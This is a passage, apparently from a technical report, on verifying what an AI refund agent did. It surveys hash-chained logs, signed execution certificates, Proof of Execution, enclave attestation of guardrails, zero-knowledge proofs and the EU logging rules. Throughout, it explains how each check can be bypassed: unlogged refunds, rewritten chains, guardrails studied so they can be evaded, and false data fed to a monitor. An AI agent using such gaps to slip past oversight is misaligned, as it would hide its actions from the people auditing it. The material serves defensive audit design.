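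A missing policy is harder to notice. Suppose the finance team's rule permits a refund, but the fraud team's rule forbids it because the customer has also disputed the charge with the bank. If the monitor loads only the finance team's rule, it correctly applies that rule and approves the refund. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the loaded policies to be checked against a list of mandatory policies that doesn't come from the component that loads them. The check can't detect a policy that is missing from that list too. The preprint also reports a flaw in its prototype. The component that admits actions and a separate reference version both accepted a payment request with a required field missing, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

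### Tamper-evident logs

A signature protects one record, and a hash chain protects the order of many. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a preprint on authorisation for agents, each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contents of row *i*)

If someone changes the amount in row 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in row 3. The auditor recomputes the chain from the start and finds the first break. The operator could still rewrite row 2 and recompute every later hash. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. The retailer could send the latest one to the bank every evening, so that only the current day's rows could be rewritten undetected.

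A chain can't reveal a refund that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao proves that this limit applies to any evidence written only by the audited party:

1. Imagine a March in which every refund obeyed the policy.
2. Now add a $900 refund that the retailer's team leaves out of its log.
3. The log, its signatures and the hashes sent to the bank are the same in both cases.
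4. An auditor who reads only these must reach the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second case.

Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that program flagged all 28.

The auditor therefore needs a record from someone else, such as the payment service's list of transactions. Suppose the monitor's log contains three refunds on an order, all correctly signed, and the payment service lists four. The log may still be a complete record of what passed through the monitor, because the fourth refund may have bypassed it. If employees use the same payment account, the auditor can't tell whether the agent or an employee issued that refund. Giving the monitor its own key to the account would usually make this clear.

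One bad refund can contradict the March claim if the approval records are complete enough to show that nobody approved it. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every refund.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an action sign a receipt for it. Even an operator with full control of the agent couldn't forge the receipt. The payment service would have to adopt the scheme, but its ordinary transaction list provides much the same evidence if the auditor gets it directly from the service.

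### Certificates checked at execution

A signed decision might remain only a document if the payment service pays without it. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, make the credential depend on a certificate, which works much like the single-use grants for delayed refunds:

1. An admission component reviews the proposed action. It signs a certificate naming the exact action, the evidence it considered, the policy version, a validity period and a single-use number.
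2. Just before execution, a broker checks the certificate against the request and the current rules and conditions.
3. If every check passes, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that action, calls the service and signs a record of the result.
4. If a check fails, it signs a record naming the failed check.

The auditor has to trust the signing keys, the broker, the services that issue credentials and revoke certificates, the log, and the payment service's refusal of requests from anyone else. The broker exists as a prototype on AWS and Kubernetes.

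Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) state in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that a verifier can check whether such an approval follows from the stated policy and evidence, but not whether the evidence is true, whether another route exists or whether the service did what the monitor approved. In each of 100 trials of their prototype for financial transfers, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded.

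### Proof of Execution

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence in one object and lists what would have to fail for that object to be misleading. It separates four roles: the agent proposes an action, a gateway approves or refuses it, an effector carries it out, and a recorder signs the history. Rhodes and Kang both work for the company AlphaBitCore, and their design exists as a preprint with a single-machine prototype.

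The object is a triple (*C*, *T*, *R*):

- *C* is the contract. It states for whom the agent acts, what it may do, under which policy and for how long, and where to check whether someone has revoked it.
- *T* is the trace, a signed record of events with links to the events that led to them. An event with an effect also points to the gateway's decision and includes hashes of its input and of the change it made.
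- *R* is the replay context, which contains the versions of the model, policy and tools, any random seeds, and captured inputs such as tool results.

A program called the validator checks that the object is well-formed and satisfies five invariants:

| Invariant | What must hold | Refund that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| *I*₁ | The run starts with a signed approval under a current contract | One under a contract that expired yesterday |
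| *I*₂ | Every effect follows a signed approval that covers it | One with an approval only for sending email |
| *I*₃ | Nothing that follows from a refusal has an effect | One paid after the gateway refused it |
| *I*₄ | All signatures and hash links are intact, and events are in order | One whose amount someone later changed from $900 to $140 |
| *I*₅ₐ | The hash of each event's declared conditions matches the replay context | One whose captured order total differs from the original |

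None of these invariants recomputes the gateway's verdict from the rule. If a bug makes the gateway approve a $900 refund, the approval has a valid signature and covers the payment, so the object passes. The auditor still needs the five fields above to catch that error.

Rhodes and Kang define security through a forgery game. The attacker may control the agent, send requests to the gateway and recorder, and collect their signed answers. The attacker then submits a triple and wins if the validator accepts it although the real run broke a guarantee, for instance because the agent issued a refund without approval. The probability of winning has this bound:

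Pr[win] ≤ *c* + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The term *c* covers forged signatures and hash collisions, and is negligible with sound cryptography. The other three cover faults in the deployment:

- ε_tc is the probability that the trace is incomplete. For example, someone with a leaked key could pay a refund without recording it.
- ε_dep is the probability that an event depended on an input that nobody declared or captured, such as an exchange rate from a web page.
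- ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock runs backwards, which could make an expired contract look current.

The proof shows that every winning forgery requires at least one of these failures, so the probability of a winning forgery is at most the sum of the failures' probabilities. If each deployment term were 1 in 1,000, the bound would be about 0.3%, however strong the signatures were. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate these terms. They also assume that nobody steals the gateway's or recorder's signing key, so the formula has no term for that.

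The incomplete trace is the hardest of these faults for an auditor to detect. Rhodes and Kang reduce it to a question about credentials:

1. Only the effector holds a credential that can move money.
2. Before each payment, the effector must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.
3. Nobody else can forge that acknowledgement.

Any refund must then have gone through the effector, which had already recorded it. The auditor can check the first condition against the payment service's list of active keys, and the second by reviewing the effector's code.

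This argument also relies on the effector describing the payment correctly, and it does not show that every recorded refund took place. If the effector crashes after the acknowledgement but before the payment, the record contains a refund that the customer never received. The payment service's transaction number resolves both problems.

If the object passes, the gateway signs an execution certificate that other systems can check. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, an overhead of 66% for a single fast call but 4% for a batch of 50. A compressed trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes, and captured inputs can add 10 to 100 times as much. In 10,000 trials of each, the validator rejected every bypass and every altered trace. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms that the mechanism works but not that it is secure, because these kinds of attack break an invariant by construction.

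### Remote attestation

So far, the auditor has to trust that the retailer runs the monitor it claims to run. Remote attestation uses hardware to provide evidence of this. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply it to an agent whose developer wants to keep the agent private:

1. The developer publishes the code of the guardrail and the program around it.
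2. The platform loads this program into an enclave, an isolated area of memory, and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The program loads the private agent and applies the guardrail to its work.
4. The platform signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the request and response.
5. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, compares it with the signed one, and checks the signature and the other hash.

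If everything matches, the response came from that program. The user has to trust the published code and the platform, which here is AWS's Nitro system. The workshop paper reports that responses and guardrail checks took 25–38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Each signed document took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour instead of one that costs $0.0104.

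Jin and colleagues warn against calling this proof of safety. Attestation proves only that a guardrail ran, and one of theirs recognised only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer could also study the published guardrail to evade it, or exploit a flaw in the program to bypass it from inside the enclave. A fixed refund rule avoids the recognition errors but could still be bypassed.

Changing the policy during a run complicates attestation. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes systems that put the policy's hash into the signed report at launch, so the auditor can check both the monitor's code and the policy it started with. If the retailer cuts its limit at noon, that part of the report still contains the morning policy's hash. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's hardware, a program can add its own data when it requests a report. The monitor could therefore include the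 current policy's hash with every decision, and the auditor could check the published code to confirm that it does so correctly.

Attested software can also receive false data. Suppose an order already has a $140 refund, but the computer hosting the enclave reports a total of $0. The monitor applies its rule correctly to that false total and approves another $140, and the attestation is still valid. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) explains that an AWS enclave has no network connection of its own, so its data passes through the host. The enclave therefore needs an encrypted connection that ends inside it, and the measured program must contain what it needs to recognise the genuine payment service. The host can then delay the data but not change it. The paper specifies this arrangement but does not test it.

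### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In Gopalakrishna's preprint, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a cap without disclosing the amount. For a refund of *v* dollars, the method would work like this:

1. The retailer computes a commitment *C* = *vG* + *rH*, where *G* and *H* are public values and *r* is a secret random number. The commitment hides *v*, and the retailer can't later claim that it stood for another amount.
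2. The auditor computes 200*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to 200 − *v*.
3. The retailer proves that both *v* and 200 − *v* lie between 0 and 2³² − 1.

For a $140 refund, 200 − *v* is 60, so the proof works. For a $260 refund, it is −60, which the arithmetic turns into an enormous number outside the range. Adding two commitments, *C*₁ + *C*₂, gives a commitment to the sum of the two refunds, so the same method could prove that the total refunded on an order is within the limit.

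One such range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. The limit needs two range statements, so the full proof presumably takes longer and is larger. The verifier trusts the cryptography and has to know that 200 is the right limit.

The proof doesn't show that *v* is the amount the customer received. The retailer could commit to $140 and pay $900. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes closing it by tying the proof to an attestation of the program that read the amount. The prototype uses a simulated attestation authority, which provides no security of its own. A payment service that signs the commitment would be simpler for the retailer.

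*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) goes further with a proof of concept that covers the agent, the request, its context and the policy together. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) also turns policies into statements for such proofs, but Gopalakrishna notes that its reported proof times came from a simulation. Such proofs can't show compliance with rules that need judgement. Proving that a language model ran correctly is possible, but it takes about 15 minutes for one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model.

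### When the auditor may not see everything

The retailer may refuse to show its fraud rules, because customers could exploit them, and privacy law may restrict what it can disclose about orders. The random number in a commitment keeps each amount hidden. If the retailer hashed only the amount, anyone could hash all 20,000 possible amounts from one cent to $200 and find the match.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log and can disclose individual events. *aiAuthZ* lets a company erase old contents without breaking the chain, but nobody can recompute the affected decisions afterwards. The proofs in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) work only for one named auditor, who can't use them to convince anyone else.

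If the policy is secret, a proof that every refund followed it doesn't reassure the bank, because the policy might allow everything. Either someone the bank trusts has to read the policy, or the retailer has to prove that it meets a publicly stated condition, such as the $200 limit. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor inside an enclave that inspects private material and answers a limited number of questions about it. Both sides can read the auditor's code, but its answers depend on a language model's judgement. The retailer's easiest solution is to disclose the refund limit and keep the fraud rules in a separate, secret policy.

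### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement for logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system after release and during use. Gopalakrishna notes that they need not be tamper-evident, and the article doesn't require attestation or zero-knowledge proofs. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the Act also doesn't specify a log of an agent's session.

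These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. A refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act in any case. In autumn 2026, the main texts stood as follows:

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system | Automatic logs |
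| prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging | Awaiting approval | Logging for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Logging for AI systems |
| IETF draft on agent identity | Work in progress, no legal force | Tamper-evident audit records |
| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | Published by a security foundation | For critical actions: approver, time, parameters and outcome |

The European standard may not settle which fields an agent's log needs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that the Act leaves the details to the standard, while the official request for the standard refers back to the Act. Article 21 of the Act lets an authority with a reasoned request obtain the logs that a provider controls, but it doesn't give the retailer's bank that right.

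*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that regulators and standards bodies are converging on tamper-evident logs. The EU and Chinese rules it quotes require logs but don't mention tamper evidence, so "tamper-evident" describes the IETF draft better than the law. Other duties depend on the industry. For example, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) mentions audit requirements in PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments, which may already cover part of the retailer's system. A bank that also wants signed decisions, or transaction lists directly from the payment service, will have to ask for them in its contract with the retailer.
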